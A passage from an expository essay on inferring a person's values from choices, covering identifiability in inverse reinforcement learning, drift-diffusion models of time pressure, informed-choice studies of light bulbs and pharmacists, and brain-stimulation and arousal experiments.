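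Later work found that these results depend on how people discount the future. In the formula, the agent discounts each further step by the same proportion, but people often seem to discount the immediate future much more steeply than the distant future. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that for agents who don't discount at a constant rate, every reward function has an alternative that leads to the same behaviour in an environment, but under which a different policy would be best for someone who does discount at a constant rate. So we might know exactly how Nora's impatience works, watch everything she does in one environment, and still not know what she would do if she were patient.

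But irrationality can sometimes make values easier to infer. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated agents with various biases in 20 random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions. When the observer knew the agent's bias, every bias but one made the rewards easier to infer, at some strength, than perfect rationality did. Optimism, where the agent overestimates the chance of good outcomes, helped most. But when the observer treated a biased agent as rational apart from random errors, the inferences could be worse than if the observer had ignored the agent's behaviour.

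Biases can help identify a person's values because rational people with different values may act the same way. In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, a far-sighted driver merges and stays in lane whether or not they care about speed. A short-sighted driver who likes speed tries to overtake, which reveals that preference.

This suggests that the best beliefs for revealing Nora's values needn't be true. We set her belief about rain to 0.5 because that separated two explanations, and it would have worked just as well if the real chance had been 0.1. We would use what she did under a false belief to work out how much she minds the rain, and then calculate whether she should rent an umbrella at the real chance, rather than assume that her choice under the false belief was best for her. This calculation needs a model of how she decides. Without one, we can only look at what she chooses when her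 beliefs are true and hope that it is a good guide.

### How much behaviour reveals about beliefs

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) covers a case where an agent's values are known but its beliefs are not. The agent is an AI system that maximises its expected utility according to its own causal model of the world. An observer sees its decisions, their results and the utility it receives, but not the model. Bellot and colleagues assume that the AI is *grounded*, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer has watched it. They ask what the observer can predict about its decisions in a new environment.

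In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the observer knows how often each one works. Then the patients start taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level. Two causal models fit all the earlier observations equally well. Under one model, the first treatment will now work for 20% of patients and the second for 80%. Under the other, the first will work for 80% and the second for 40%. The observer can't tell which model the AI has learned, so they can't predict which treatment it will choose.

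Behaviour still provides some information. The AI's *preference gap* is the utility it expects from one treatment minus the utility it expects from the other, and it can range from −1 to 1. The observer can infer from the earlier observations that the gap is at least −0.4 for the second treatment over the first, and at least −0.8 for the first over the second. The observer could rule out a treatment only if one of these lower bounds were above zero.

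Watching the AI in more environments tightens the bounds and sometimes lets the observer rule out a decision. However, if the AI learns that the environment has changed in some unspecified way, the bounds fall to −1 and its past behaviour can't be used to predict what it will do. Some beliefs can't be inferred from behaviour in any case, such as whether the AI believes that a patient would have done equally well had they belonged to a different social group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any behaviour is consistent with the AI believing this, so no behaviour can show that it believes its decisions are unfair in this sense.

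So far, the observer has seen the AI's utility. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that pursues its own idea of health instead of the measure that the observer records. If the AI's idea indicates health at least 90% of the time when the recorded measure does, the bounds weaken to −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, the bounds fall to −1. We start in this last position with Nora, because we are trying to find her utility.

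### Telling shoppers about light bulbs

Most studies of real shoppers treat the choices of better-informed people as the standard for everyone else. They don't estimate people's beliefs and values separately.

Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, changed what people knew about light bulbs. Compact fluorescent bulbs cost more than incandescent ones, but they last longer and use much less electricity. In an online experiment, people with a $10 shopping budget chose between the two kinds at a range of prices. The researchers told a randomly chosen group how much each kind would cost to run, gave a control group other information, and asked everyone to choose again. Learning about the running costs raised the average amount people would pay for the fluorescent bulbs by about $2.30.

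Allcott and Taubinsky treat the choice people made after receiving the information as the correct one, and use the change in their choices to measure how far they had undervalued fluorescent bulbs. They conclude that a moderate subsidy could make people better off. But many people still preferred incandescent bulbs after learning what they cost to run, so lack of information alone didn't justify banning incandescent bulbs. In a second experiment, in shops, similar information had no detectable effect on which bulbs people bought.

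The $2.30 measures a mistake only if the information worked by correcting beliefs. People might also have taken a message about the savings from one kind of bulb as a hint to choose it. We could test this with people who had overestimated the savings. The true figure should make them pay less for fluorescent bulbs, whereas a hint would make them pay more.

The effect of attention is harder to interpret. Some people may have known about the running costs but not thought about them until the researchers mentioned them. If they had been neglecting the costs, the reminder corrected a mistake. But the reminder might also have made them forget that they dislike the colour of fluorescent light, in which case their second choice was worse. Either way, they become willing to pay more. To interpret that change, we have to decide how much attention the running costs deserve.

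Finally, reading about electricity might make someone care more about saving energy for its own sake. We can partly check for this by looking at how much they offer for a bulb. If they learn that it saves $10 more than they thought and offer $15 more, they aren't just thinking about their bills. But if they offer $8 more, we can't conclude that their values stayed the same, because they might have cared less about savings that arrive years later and more about the environment.

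### Comparing pharmacists with everyone else

Researchers can also study informed choices by finding people who already know a lot. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (2015), Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues used household shopping records to find out who pays extra for national brands. At a large pharmacy chain, 100 Bayer aspirin cost $6.29, while the chain's own aspirin, with the same dose of the same active ingredient, cost $1.99. The average shopper chose a national brand over a store brand in 26% of their headache remedy purchases, and pharmacists did so in 9% of theirs.

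Bronnenberg and colleagues use the pharmacists' choices to estimate what other people would buy if they knew as much, after adjusting for differences such as income. If they are right, many of the people who pay extra for brands are making a mistake. The light bulb result might have come from a message that pushed people towards one product on the day, but the gap between pharmacists and other shoppers did not. However, people were not randomly assigned to become pharmacists. Pharmacists may differ from other shoppers in ways unrelated to their knowledge of aspirin, and years of training may have changed their tastes as well as their beliefs.

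A second comparison makes some of these explanations less likely. For pantry staples such as salt and sugar, the share of spending that went to national brands was 12 percentage points lower among chefs than among similar people who weren't chefs. It would be a coincidence if both professions attracted people who dislike brands. Across hundreds of other products, the researchers found that mistakes accounted for a sizeable part of the extra people pay for branded health products, but a much smaller part for most food and drink. The obvious explanation is that people can judge food by tasting it, but it could also be that people, including experts, enjoy familiar food brands.

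A further difficulty is that a person's beliefs about a headache pill may affect how well it works. Suppose Nora trusts Bayer, and her headaches go away faster when she takes a pill she trusts. She may then be right to pay extra for Bayer, even though a pharmacist who did the same would be wasting money. If we taught her what the pharmacist knows, she would switch to the store brand and might have worse headaches. Her informed choice would be best given her new beliefs, but it would not show that her old choice was a mistake.

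With a causal model of Nora's brain, we could measure each of these effects. We could change what she believes about the ingredients while holding fixed how much attention she pays to the price, how much she likes the packaging and how much relief she expects. But we would have to choose what to hold fixed. She might go on buying Bayer if we kept her expectation of relief fixed, even though she knew the pills were the same, but switch if we let that expectation change with her other beliefs. Either purchase would be an informed choice, and we would need some further reason to say which reflects what she values.

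## Changing how long a person can think

Nora could know everything a pharmacist knows about aspirin and still buy brand-name Bayer because her bus is about to leave. Psychologists have a detailed model of how time affects choices like this. If the model is right, we can use the lunches she chooses when rushed and when unhurried to work out what she would choose with as much time as she liked. To treat that choice as what she values, we also have to decide which parts of her decision process express her values and which interfere with them.

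### How evidence builds up to a choice

The *drift-diffusion model*, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, describes a decision between two options as a running total of evidence. For Nora, evidence for fruit (option A) raises the total and evidence for cake (option B) lowers it. Evidence here means anything that inclines her towards an option, such as remembering how the cake tasted last week.

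The total starts at *x*₀, which is zero unless one option has a head start. In each short interval Δ*t*, it changes by *v*Δ*t* plus a random amount with a standard deviation of *s*√Δ*t*. The *drift*, *v*, is how quickly the evidence favours fruit on average, and *s* is the amount of noise. Nora takes the fruit if the total reaches an upper bound, +*a*, before it reaches a lower bound, −*a*. Otherwise she takes the cake. The probability that she takes the fruit is

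*P*(A) = [1 − exp(−2*v*(*x*₀ + *a*)/*s*²)] / [1 − exp(−4*va*/*s*²)].

Researchers usually assume that time pressure brings the bounds closer together, so people settle for less evidence. *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay* (Chen and Krajbich, 2018) says that a large body of research supports this and finds that pressure doesn't change the drift. In some versions of the model, the bounds also close in while the person is deciding. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of how the model applies to people in traffic, cautions that closing bounds represent the urgency a person may feel under time pressure and don't measure the pressure itself.

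Suppose Nora's drift is 0.5, her noise is 1 and she starts at −0.25, slightly on the side of cake. Her bounds are at ±0.5 when she is rushed and ±2 when she isn't.

Rushed: *P*(A) = (1 − e^−0.25) / (1 − e^−1) = 0.221/0.632 ≈ 35%

Unhurried: *P*(A) = (1 − e^−1.75) / (1 − e^−4) = 0.826/0.982 ≈ 84%

So she mostly chooses cake in a hurry and fruit when she has time, although the evidence favours fruit equally in both conditions. In a hurry, she starts three times as far from the fruit bound as from the cake bound, and she often reaches the cake bound before the drift can offset this. When she has time, the bounds are wide and her starting point hardly matters. She switches from mostly cake to mostly fruit as the bounds widen past about ±0.74.

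Without the head start, she would take fruit 62% of the time when rushed and 88% when unhurried. Hurry would then make her choices more random, but it would never make her choose cake more often than fruit.

### Recovering the drift

If we know where the bounds are, we can work backwards from the two percentages to the drift. For each drift Nora might have, there is one starting point that gives 35% fruit when she is rushed. We can then calculate how often she would take fruit when she isn't rushed.

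| Drift | Starting point that gives 35% fruit when rushed | Predicted share of fruit when unhurried |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | −0.09 | 25% |
| 0 | −0.15 | 46% |
| 0.25 | −0.20 | 69% |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 84% |
| 1 | −0.32 | 97% |

Since she takes fruit 84% of the time, her drift must be 0.5. We can infer this because we have assumed that we know what the new condition changes in her decision process and what it leaves alone, as we did when we raised the satisficer's standard.

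We can't find the bounds from her choices alone. If neither option has a head start, the formula simplifies to 1/(1 + exp(−2*va*/*s*²)). *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out that economists know this as the logit model. The formula depends on *v* and *a* only through their product, so someone with a drift of 0.5 and bounds at ±2 chooses fruit 88% of the time, as does someone with a drift of 2 and bounds at ±0.5. But if we measure time in seconds, the first person takes about 3 seconds on average and the second about 0.2, so we can tell them apart by timing their choices.

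Response times don't reveal the overall scale. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) explains that the drift, the bounds and the noise can be rescaled together without changing the response times, so researchers fix the noise at a convenient value. Fixing the noise is as harmless as doubling all of Nora's rewards.

The sign flip is a more serious problem. To infer her values from the drift, we have to assume something like *v* = *k*(*u*(fruit) − *u*(cake)), where *u* is how much she values each dessert and the weight *k* is positive. If the signs of *k* and both values were reversed, her choices and response times would be the same under every deadline.

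### What the speed of a choice reveals

People usually choose faster when they prefer one option more strongly. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) uses this regularity to infer preferences without assuming a particular model of noise.

They assume that a person's valuation of each option fluctuates, and that the person always takes the option that seems better at that moment. The person's preference is whichever option has the higher value on average. Without assumptions about the fluctuations, we can't infer anything about this preference from how often the person picks each option. In their example, someone chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a lottery that pays 20 with a probability of 1/20. The person's attitude to risk varies, and they take the sure payment 60% of the time. But they prefer the lottery on average, because they value it much more than the sure payment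 when they choose it, and the difference is much smaller when they choose the payment.

Response times can reveal this. If strong preferences produce quick choices, this person should choose the lottery quickly and the sure payment slowly. Let *p* be the share of occasions on which someone chooses *x* over *y*, and let *F*ₓ(*t*) and *F*ᵧ(*t*) be the shares of their *x* and *y* choices that they have made by time *t*. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the person prefers *x*, or is at least indifferent, if

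*F*ᵧ(*t*) ≤ [*p*/(1 − *p*)] *F*ₓ(*t*) for every *t*.

By any deadline we pick, the person must have chosen *x* at least as often as *y*. We only need to know that people choose faster when their preference at the moment of choice is stronger, not exactly how much faster.

If we also assume that the fluctuations are symmetric around the average, we can infer preferences between options that we never offered together. Suppose Nora chooses fruit over cake slowly and fruit over yoghurt quickly. Cake must then be closer to fruit in value than yoghurt is, so she prefers cake to yoghurt. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues compare the response times at percentile (1 − *p*)/*p* for each pair, where *p* is how often she chooses fruit. If she picks fruit over cake 80% of the time, we use the time by which she has made a quarter of her fruit choices. Comparing average times could give the wrong answer. *ResponseRank*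 (2025) applies the same general idea to training AI systems on people's comparisons, using response times as a signal of how strongly someone prefers one answer to another.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also prove that their test always finds the right preference if the data come from a drift-diffusion model with no head start. But Nora has a head start towards cake. When she is rushed, she has taken cake more often than fruit by every deadline, so the test indicates that she prefers cake. When she isn't rushed, her quickest choices are mostly cake and the rest are mostly fruit, so the test gives no answer.

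This matters because Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suggest using the test when a person's majority choice differs between two frames, to find out which frame reveals their true preference. For Nora, the test would select the rushed frame. The theorem still holds, but its assumption fails if she takes cake quickly because she started near it rather than because she wants it more. We would need to know what her head start means before trusting the test.

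### Whether hurry makes people generous

Experiments on generosity show how hard it is to find out how time pressure affects people's choices, let alone what it reveals about their values. In 2012 David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak argued that people are intuitively cooperative and become more selfish when they reflect. In their experiments, each member of a group of four could contribute money to a common pot, which the researchers doubled and split equally, so contributors got back only 50 cents of each dollar they put in. The Los Angeles Times (2012) reported that people who decided within 10 seconds gave 67% of their money, while those who took longer gave 53%. This gap alone could mean that generous people decide faster, so the researchers also ran experiments in which they told some people to hurry and others to wait.

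Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated one of these experiments in 21 studies, with the analysis planned in advance. People under time pressure contributed 0.37 percentage points less in the replication, whereas they had contributed 8.6 points more in the original data.

Bouwmeester and colleagues told some people to hurry, but 65.9% of them missed the deadline. Among people who followed the timing instructions, the hurried group contributed 10.37 points more than the other group, compared with a difference of 15.31 points in the original data. But if generous people tend to decide quickly, excluding those who missed the deadline raises the share of generous people in the hurried group. The researchers concluded that their results fit this explanation, with hurry having no effect on cooperation.

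Other researchers designed experiments in which more people would meet the deadline. In 2018, *Is intuition really cooperative?* reported more cooperation under time pressure, which it described as the first such result from a group independent of the original researchers. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* objected that 10 seconds is long enough to reason, especially when people have unlimited time to read the instructions first. In its experiment, which put the instructions and the decision on one screen with a short time limit, people cooperated less.

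The results for simple giving are mixed too. *Altruism, fast and slow?* combined 60 experiments that encouraged people to rely on intuition. People became more selfish in 57% of them and more generous in 43%, but the effect was indistinguishable from zero in 78% of the experiments and overall.

An average near zero might mean that hurry affects nobody, or that it makes some people more generous and others more selfish, just as Nora's two possible worlds gave the same average. To find out, Chen and Krajbich tested the same people under different time limits. Each of 102 participants made 200 choices about dividing money with a stranger. In one choice, they could keep 95 units and give the stranger 18, or keep 85 and give the stranger 21. They had to decide within two seconds in 50 of the choices, had to wait ten seconds before deciding in another 50, and could take as long as they liked in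 the other 100.

Chen and Krajbich measured generosity by a number β, assuming that people maximise their own payoff minus β times the amount by which it exceeds the stranger's. In the example, someone should take the generous option if their β is above about 0.77. Under time pressure, people who were generous when they could take their time became more generous, and selfish people became more selfish. Having to wait made selfish people less selfish, but its effect on generous people was too weak to be clear.

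Without a head start, narrower bounds would have had the opposite effect, moving both generous and selfish people towards choosing at random. Chen and Krajbich therefore proposed that people start nearer to the option they usually choose. On a scale from 0 at the generous bound to 1 at the selfish bound, they estimated an average starting point of 0.40 for people who became more generous under time pressure and 0.55 for people who became more selfish. They fitted the model only to choices made without a time limit, and the starting points still predicted how people responded to time pressure.

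The experiment supports head starts, but it doesn't show that the drift stays the same under time pressure. Chen and Krajbich relied on earlier research for that claim, because the time limits distorted the response times too much for them to fit the model to the rushed and delayed choices.

### Whether hurry changes the evidence

Hurry may also change what people think about. Teoh, Yao and colleagues (2020) found that time pressure tended to make people look first at their own payoff (*Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice*). If Nora has time to notice only how the cake looks, not how sleepy it will make her, hurry changes the drift itself.

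In *Information Prioritization Underpins the Flexible Expression of Social Preferences Under Time Constraints*, Teoh, Cho and Hutcherson (2025) asked participants to accept a proposed division of money with another person or choose $50 for each of them. Participants had either 1.5 or 10 seconds per round, and had to move a mouse over each of the two proposed payoffs to see it. When their decision was final, they left at least one payoff unseen in about 60% of the short rounds and 6% of the long ones. In a second version, the other person could veto the decision and leave both with nothing. Participants then left a payoff unseen in only 33% of the short rounds.

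Time pressure again strengthened the link between people's general attitude to others and their choices. But Teoh and colleagues explain this by what people looked at, without assuming a head start. Selfish people checked their own payoff first, generous people were more inclined to check the other person's first, and pressure often stopped them from checking both. The researchers analysed only 200 of the 439 people they recruited. They excluded the rest for reasons such as failing comprehension checks or often choosing without looking at anything, so the results may not describe people who respond to pressure by guessing.

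Attention could also explain Nora's lunch choices, which fit a constant drift with a head start and a changing drift without one equally well.

| | Head start, constant drift | No head start, changing drift |
|---|---|---|
| Drift when rushed | 0.5 | −0.62 |
| Drift when unhurried | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| Share of fruit when rushed | 35% | 35% |
| Share of fruit when unhurried | 84% | 84% |
| Average time when rushed | cake 0.14 s, fruit 0.31 s | 0.24 s for both |
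| Average time when unhurried | cake 2.7 s, fruit 3.3 s | 3.3 s for both |

In the first explanation, the evidence favours fruit even at the lunches where she mostly takes cake, whereas in the second it favours cake whenever she is rushed. If the drift represents her values, the second explanation also violates the invariance assumption, unless we treat her narrower attention as a mistake.

Response times can distinguish the two. *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data* (2016) proves that when the starting point is midway between the bounds, both choices take the same time on average. So if Nora takes cake faster than fruit, that is evidence of a head start. It isn't conclusive, because the drift might vary from lunch to lunch, and response times include the time she takes to see the desserts and reach for one. *A causal role for the right frontal eye fields in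 value comparison* warns that head starts and changes in drift affect choices so similarly that its estimates may show opposite changes in the two when neither really changed.

The drift may change within a single decision, as when Nora's attention moves from the taste of the cake to its price. Nearly all the traffic models in *Knowing When to Move* allow for this, because the gap between cars keeps changing while a person decides whether to cross. Replacing a changing drift with its average simplifies the calculations, but *Time-Averaged Drift Approximations are Inconsistent for Inference in Drift Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that it gives inconsistent estimates, which need not approach the right answer even with unlimited data.

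Hurry can also draw attention away from temptations. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* describes an experiment in which people under time pressure became less biased towards immediate rewards. They paid more attention to how much money they would get and less to when they would get it. If Nora responded to hurry this way, her rushed choices might serve her long-term interests better than her unhurried ones.

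With a causal model of her brain, we could widen her bounds or change what she pays attention to, each without affecting the other. Laboratory deadlines don't separate the two as cleanly. Separating them would let us check whether the drift is the same at both kinds of lunch and, if it isn't, which considerations she leaves out when she is rushed.

### Is the head start a bias?

Suppose the first explanation is right, and Nora has a constant drift towards fruit and a head start towards cake. Chen and Krajbich come close to treating the drift as a person's values and the head start as a bias when they define a preference as the option someone would choose with unlimited time. As the bounds move apart, the head start stops mattering and the sign of the drift determines the choice. This definition assumes that unlimited time is the right condition for finding out what someone prefers. If we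 defined preferences by snap decisions instead, the head start would be Nora's preference, and the drift would slowly lead her away from it.

Finding where a head start comes from may help us learn what it is. Lopez-Persem, Domenech and Pessiglione (2016), in *How prior preferences determine decision-making frames and biases in the human brain*, asked 24 people to rate foods, music and magazines one at a time. The participants then chose between items from two categories, such as a jazz album and a rock album, after being told which categories were coming. Even when they had rated both items equally, they chose the one from the category they generally preferred about 66% of the time, and they were about a third of a second faster when they chose from that category. A shift in the starting point explained this better than a change in drift, and the shift was larger when someone liked one category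 much more than the other. A second group of 23 people behaved the same way.

On this evidence, the head start summarises what the person has liked before, so it isn't arbitrary. A doctor similarly begins with a guess about what is wrong with a patient before seeing test results. Lopez-Persem and colleagues call the head start a bias because it affected choices between items that people had rated equally. Calling it a bias makes sense if the ratings measure everything that matters to someone about an album. But a jazz fan who wants to support jazz musicians might rate both albums equally for enjoyment and still have a good reason to pick the jazz one.

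Nora might have a head start towards cake because cake has usually been the better dessert. Her head start then reflects her values but is only a rough guide to today's cake, so we should trust the evidence she gathers when she has time. Or she might have it because the canteen puts the cake nearest the door, which has nothing to do with what she values. She might also value the head start itself. For example, someone inclined to keep a promise before considering what they could gain by breaking it may see that inclination as part of their character, and would not want us to correct for it.

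The drift can be biased too. In *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, participants judged whether they were visiting a desirable or an undesirable factory. The best-fitting model had a head start towards the desirable answer and a drift that depended on which kind of factory it was. *Humans strategically shift decision bias by flexibly adjusting sensory evidence accumulation* studied people detecting targets and found that a bias they had adopted strategically acted mainly by changing the drift. The researchers could identify the bias in both experiments because there was a correct answer. Nobody can check Nora's preference for fruit that way, so even an exact measurement of her drift wouldn't show how much of it was bias.

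### When thinking more makes choices worse

Extra time helps only if people use it well. In Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), 49 students compared brands of strawberry jam. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did about the jams had preferences that agreed less with experts' ratings than the other students' preferences did. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Both those who analysed their reasons and those who evaluated every feature of every course made choices that matched expert opinion less well than the choices of students who did neither.

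Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons can focus people's attention on the wrong criteria. If Nora had to explain her choice of dessert, she might talk about calories and price because they are easy to put into words, and then choose by them even if she cares more about taste. Evaluating every feature can instead make all the options seem more alike. In the drift-diffusion model, the first effect can change the direction of the drift, and the second can bring it closer to zero. Widening the bounds wouldn't correct either problem.

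The jam study was small. The second was larger and found a similar pattern with a very different kind of choice, but it came from the same two researchers, so it isn't an independent replication. Both studies also changed how the students thought, not just how long they had. They are evidence against asking people to justify their preferences, which is a common way of getting them to reflect, but not against giving them more time to think.

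Their standard was expert opinion, but an expert on jam doesn't necessarily know which jam a particular student likes. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that the attitudes people form after thinking about their reasons might be better informed and less impulsive. They still expect such changes to do harm in some cases, because they assume that people left to themselves often form satisfactory preferences. A student who abandons the experts' favourite jam after ten minutes of reflection may have lost sight of what she likes or realised that she never liked it much, and her distance from the experts would be the same either way.

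## Changing emotions and brain activity

Nora could know everything about the desserts, have all afternoon to decide, and still choose differently when she is sad or frightened. Researchers have altered people's feelings and disrupted parts of their brains to see how their choices change. In several of these experiments, people chose differently but went on judging the options as before. To conclude that the intervention stopped people from acting on their values but left those values unchanged, we have to assume that people's judgements express their values better than their choices do.

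### Accepting an offer that still seems unfair

In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide some money and another accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer, but many people turn down low ones.

In *Diminishing Reciprocal Fairness by Disrupting the Right Prefrontal Cortex*, Knoch, Pascual-Leone and colleagues (2006) studied a region near the front of the brain that neuroscientists associate with self-control. Disrupting this region should make people reject more unfair offers if it holds back an urge to reject them, or fewer if it holds back the temptation to take the money.

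The 52 participants were responders in games about how to split 20 Swiss francs. Before they played, 19 of them received 15 minutes of magnetic pulses that temporarily reduced activity in this region. Another 17 received the pulses on the left side of the brain, and 16 received a sham treatment. When a human proposer offered only 4 francs, people accepted 44.7% of the time after pulses to the right side, 14.7% after pulses to the left and 9.3% after the sham.

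Yet all three groups rated the 4-franc offer as about equally unfair. People who received pulses to the right side also accepted it almost as quickly as an equal split, while the other two groups took much longer. When a computer picked the offers at random, the pulses made no clear difference. This fits the idea that the region helps people punish unfair treatment, since nobody is to blame for a random offer.

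The groups were small, and the difference between right and left only just reached statistical significance. *Brain stimulation reveals distinct motives underlying reciprocal punishment and reward* (Micheli, Negrini and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea again with a preregistered plan. In three separate sessions, each of 33 people received pulses to the right-hand region, pulses to a region in the middle of the front of the brain, and a sham. They saw how someone had divided some money and could then punish or reward that person, sometimes at their own expense and sometimes for free. The main analysis covered the 25 people who had punished or rewarded often enough in the sham session, though most results held for all 33. Pulses to either region made people punish greed less when punishing cost them money, and again their ratings of fairness didn't change.

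This experiment also dealt with a weakness in the original. The pulses that Knoch and colleagues used keep working for only about seven minutes after the treatment ends, about half as long as the treatment itself. Participants rated the offers after playing all their games, when the effect might have been wearing off. The pulses that Micheli and colleagues used work for about an hour, and their participants finished everything within 35 minutes.

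The pulses also affected people's choices when punishing and rewarding were free, which weaker control over selfishness wouldn't by itself explain. People who had been treated greedily punished less, and rewards went up. Micheli and colleagues concluded that none of the mechanisms they had set out to test could explain all the results. They suggested that these regions also restrain an urge to repay kindness beyond what fairness requires. *Empathy Moderates the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* (Brüne, Scheele and colleagues, 2012) reports that the effect on costly punishment also depends on how empathetic a person is.

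Researchers have also found a gap between choices and judgements using another technique. MindBlog's *Our sense of fairness changes with weak electric stimulation* (2013) describes an experiment by Ruff and colleagues in which a weak current changed how much people complied with a fairness norm but not what they believed the norm required.

A similar gap appears in choices between money now and more money later. In *Lateral prefrontal cortex and self control*, Figner and colleagues (2010) used magnetic pulses to disrupt a region on the left side of the front of the brain. People then chose immediate rewards over larger delayed ones more often, but their ratings of the rewards stayed the same. Their choices also stayed the same when both rewards were in the future, such as the $20 in two weeks or $30 in four described in Live Science's *Seat of Temptation Found in the Brain*. Disrupting the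 right side had no such effect. A later experiment with magnetic pulses, *Causal Evidence for the Dependence of the Magnitude Effect*, links the same part of the brain to people's greater patience when larger sums are at stake. This supports the region's role in patience, but the experiment was not designed to repeat the comparison between choices and ratings.

### What an unchanged rating shows

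Knoch and colleagues write that people with this region disrupted "behave as if they can no longer implement their fairness goals". In our terms, this means the pulses changed the planner but not the reward function. This would be an important result, because it would separate values from mistakes using a second kind of evidence alongside choices.

But giving a rating is also a behavior, so the no-free-lunch theorem applies to ratings as well as choices. Trusting people's ratings but not their choices is a normative assumption, like trusting people only when they talk about how they want their lives to go.

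At least three accounts of the ultimatum game fit the results.

| What the responder values without the pulses | What the pulses do |
|---|---|
| Punishing unfairness more than 4 francs | Stop her from acting on this value |
| 4 francs more than punishing unfairness | Free her from a social rule that she follows but doesn't care about |
| Punishing unfairness more than 4 francs | Make her care less about unfairness |

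In every row, she rejects the offer without the pulses and accepts it with them. She also rates it as unfair throughout, because the researchers asked how fair the offer was, not how much its unfairness mattered to her. Someone can recognise that an offer is unfair without minding very much. Micheli and colleagues also asked how socially appropriate each division was, but they paid participants for matching the most common answer in another group. The answers therefore measure what participants think others approve of, which they could know without agreeing.

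We could learn more by asking responders, while the pulses were still working, whether they wished they could bring themselves to reject the offer. A "yes" would favour the first row, provided we trusted their answer more than their choice.

Figner and colleagues' ratings are closer to what we want because they concern how people value the rewards, but rating a reward is a different task from choosing between two. Figner and colleagues suggested that the left-hand region acts after the brain has valued the rewards. *Activity in dlPFC and its effective connectivity to vmPFC*, a brain-imaging study, argues instead that the region influences how the brain values them at the moment of choice. If the imaging study is right, disrupting the region changes how much people value the immediate reward, but only while they are choosing. We would then have two valuations of the same $20 and would need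 a reason to prefer the one people give when nothing is at stake.

Treating whatever stays the same as the value is also a problem. Suppose we disrupted another part of Nora's brain and she began to rate cake above fruit while still choosing fruit. By the same reasoning, we would conclude that her choices express her values and that the disruption affected only her ratings. We would then trust her ratings in the first experiment and her choices in the second.

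We do learn from these experiments that the brain produces judgements of fairness and decisions about unfair offers in at least partly separate ways. If the pulses had worked by making a 4-franc offer seem fair, the ratings should have gone up, and they did not. If we had some other reason to trust the judgements, we could use the experiments to find out which choices were mistakes.

### A drug that changes how people treat strangers

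Researchers studying drugs have drawn the opposite conclusion from a similar pattern. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (2015), Crockett, Siegel and colleagues gave volunteers either citalopram, an antidepressant that strengthens the effect of the chemical messenger serotonin, or levodopa, which the brain converts into another messenger, dopamine. The volunteers then decided whether to inflict painful electric shocks on themselves or a stranger for money. Most people are more reluctant to hurt a stranger than themselves. Citalopram made people more reluctant to hurt either, while levodopa reduced the extra reluctance to hurt the stranger.

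Neither drug changed how painful the shocks felt, so Crockett and colleagues inferred that the drugs changed how much people cared about harm. In the ultimatum game, choices also changed while judgements of unfairness stayed the same, but Knoch and colleagues inferred that people still had their fairness goals and couldn't act on them. The conclusions differ because Crockett and colleagues treated the feeling of pain as a perception, which can stay the same while the value of avoiding pain changes, whereas Knoch and colleagues treated the judgement of unfairness as a sign of the value itself.

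Citalopram might also have changed the planner. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior*, a review of this research, discusses the hypothesis that serotonin makes people hold back from acting when they expect a bad outcome. If so, people on citalopram might avoid giving shocks because it makes them hesitant, not because they care more about the stranger. We could test this by making the shocks happen unless people act to prevent them. Hesitant people would then allow more shocks, while people who cared more would prevent more. The result would be good evidence about how the drug works. But if the drug did make people care more, we would still have to decide whether they had cared too little before or cared too much now.

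### Answering in the heat of the moment

Researchers can also alter feelings without drugs or magnets. In *The Heat of the Moment*, Ariely and Loewenstein (2006) asked male students at Berkeley about sex, both when the students were sexually aroused and when they weren't. The students answered on a scale from 0 ("no") to 100 ("yes"). Of the 35 participants, 24 answered in both states.

| Question | Not aroused | Aroused |
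|---|---|---|
| Would you always use a condom if you didn't know a new partner's sexual history? | 88 | 69 |
| Would you tell a woman you loved her to increase the chance of sex? | 30 | 51 |
| Would you keep trying to have sex after your date says no? | 20 | 45 |
| Can a woman who is a good friend give you a sexually transmitted disease? | 86 | 89 |

The students knew about the risk of disease in both states, but they were less willing to do anything about it when aroused. The researchers didn't observe what the students actually did, and couldn't supervise them while they answered. Arousal might also have made the students more willing to admit things, though it changed their answers about as much on questions that weren't embarrassing.

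Imhoff and Schmidt, in *Sexual Disinhibition under Sexual Arousal*, repeated the study in a laboratory with recorded erotic and neutral stories, in two experiments with 84 and 86 participants, including women. Arousal made both sexes more willing to consider risky or unusual sexual behaviour, but not other behaviour that people disapprove of. This makes it less likely that aroused participants were answering carelessly. However, the researchers excluded 16 people from the first experiment and 19 from the second because the stories hadn't aroused them, or because they were aroused without hearing an erotic one. With everyone included, the effect was weaker, and in the second experiment it was no longer statistically significant. *Love on the Brain*, a thesis with 91 participants, also found a smaller effect than the original. Arousal probably changes these answers, but by less than the table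 suggests.

Most of us would say that a man who would ignore a refusal only when aroused is failing to live up to his values, because we think that respecting a refusal matters more than what he wants at that moment. Our judgment doesn't depend on his aroused answers being inaccurate. Ariely and Loewenstein suspect that those answers predict how he would behave when aroused better than his calm answers do.

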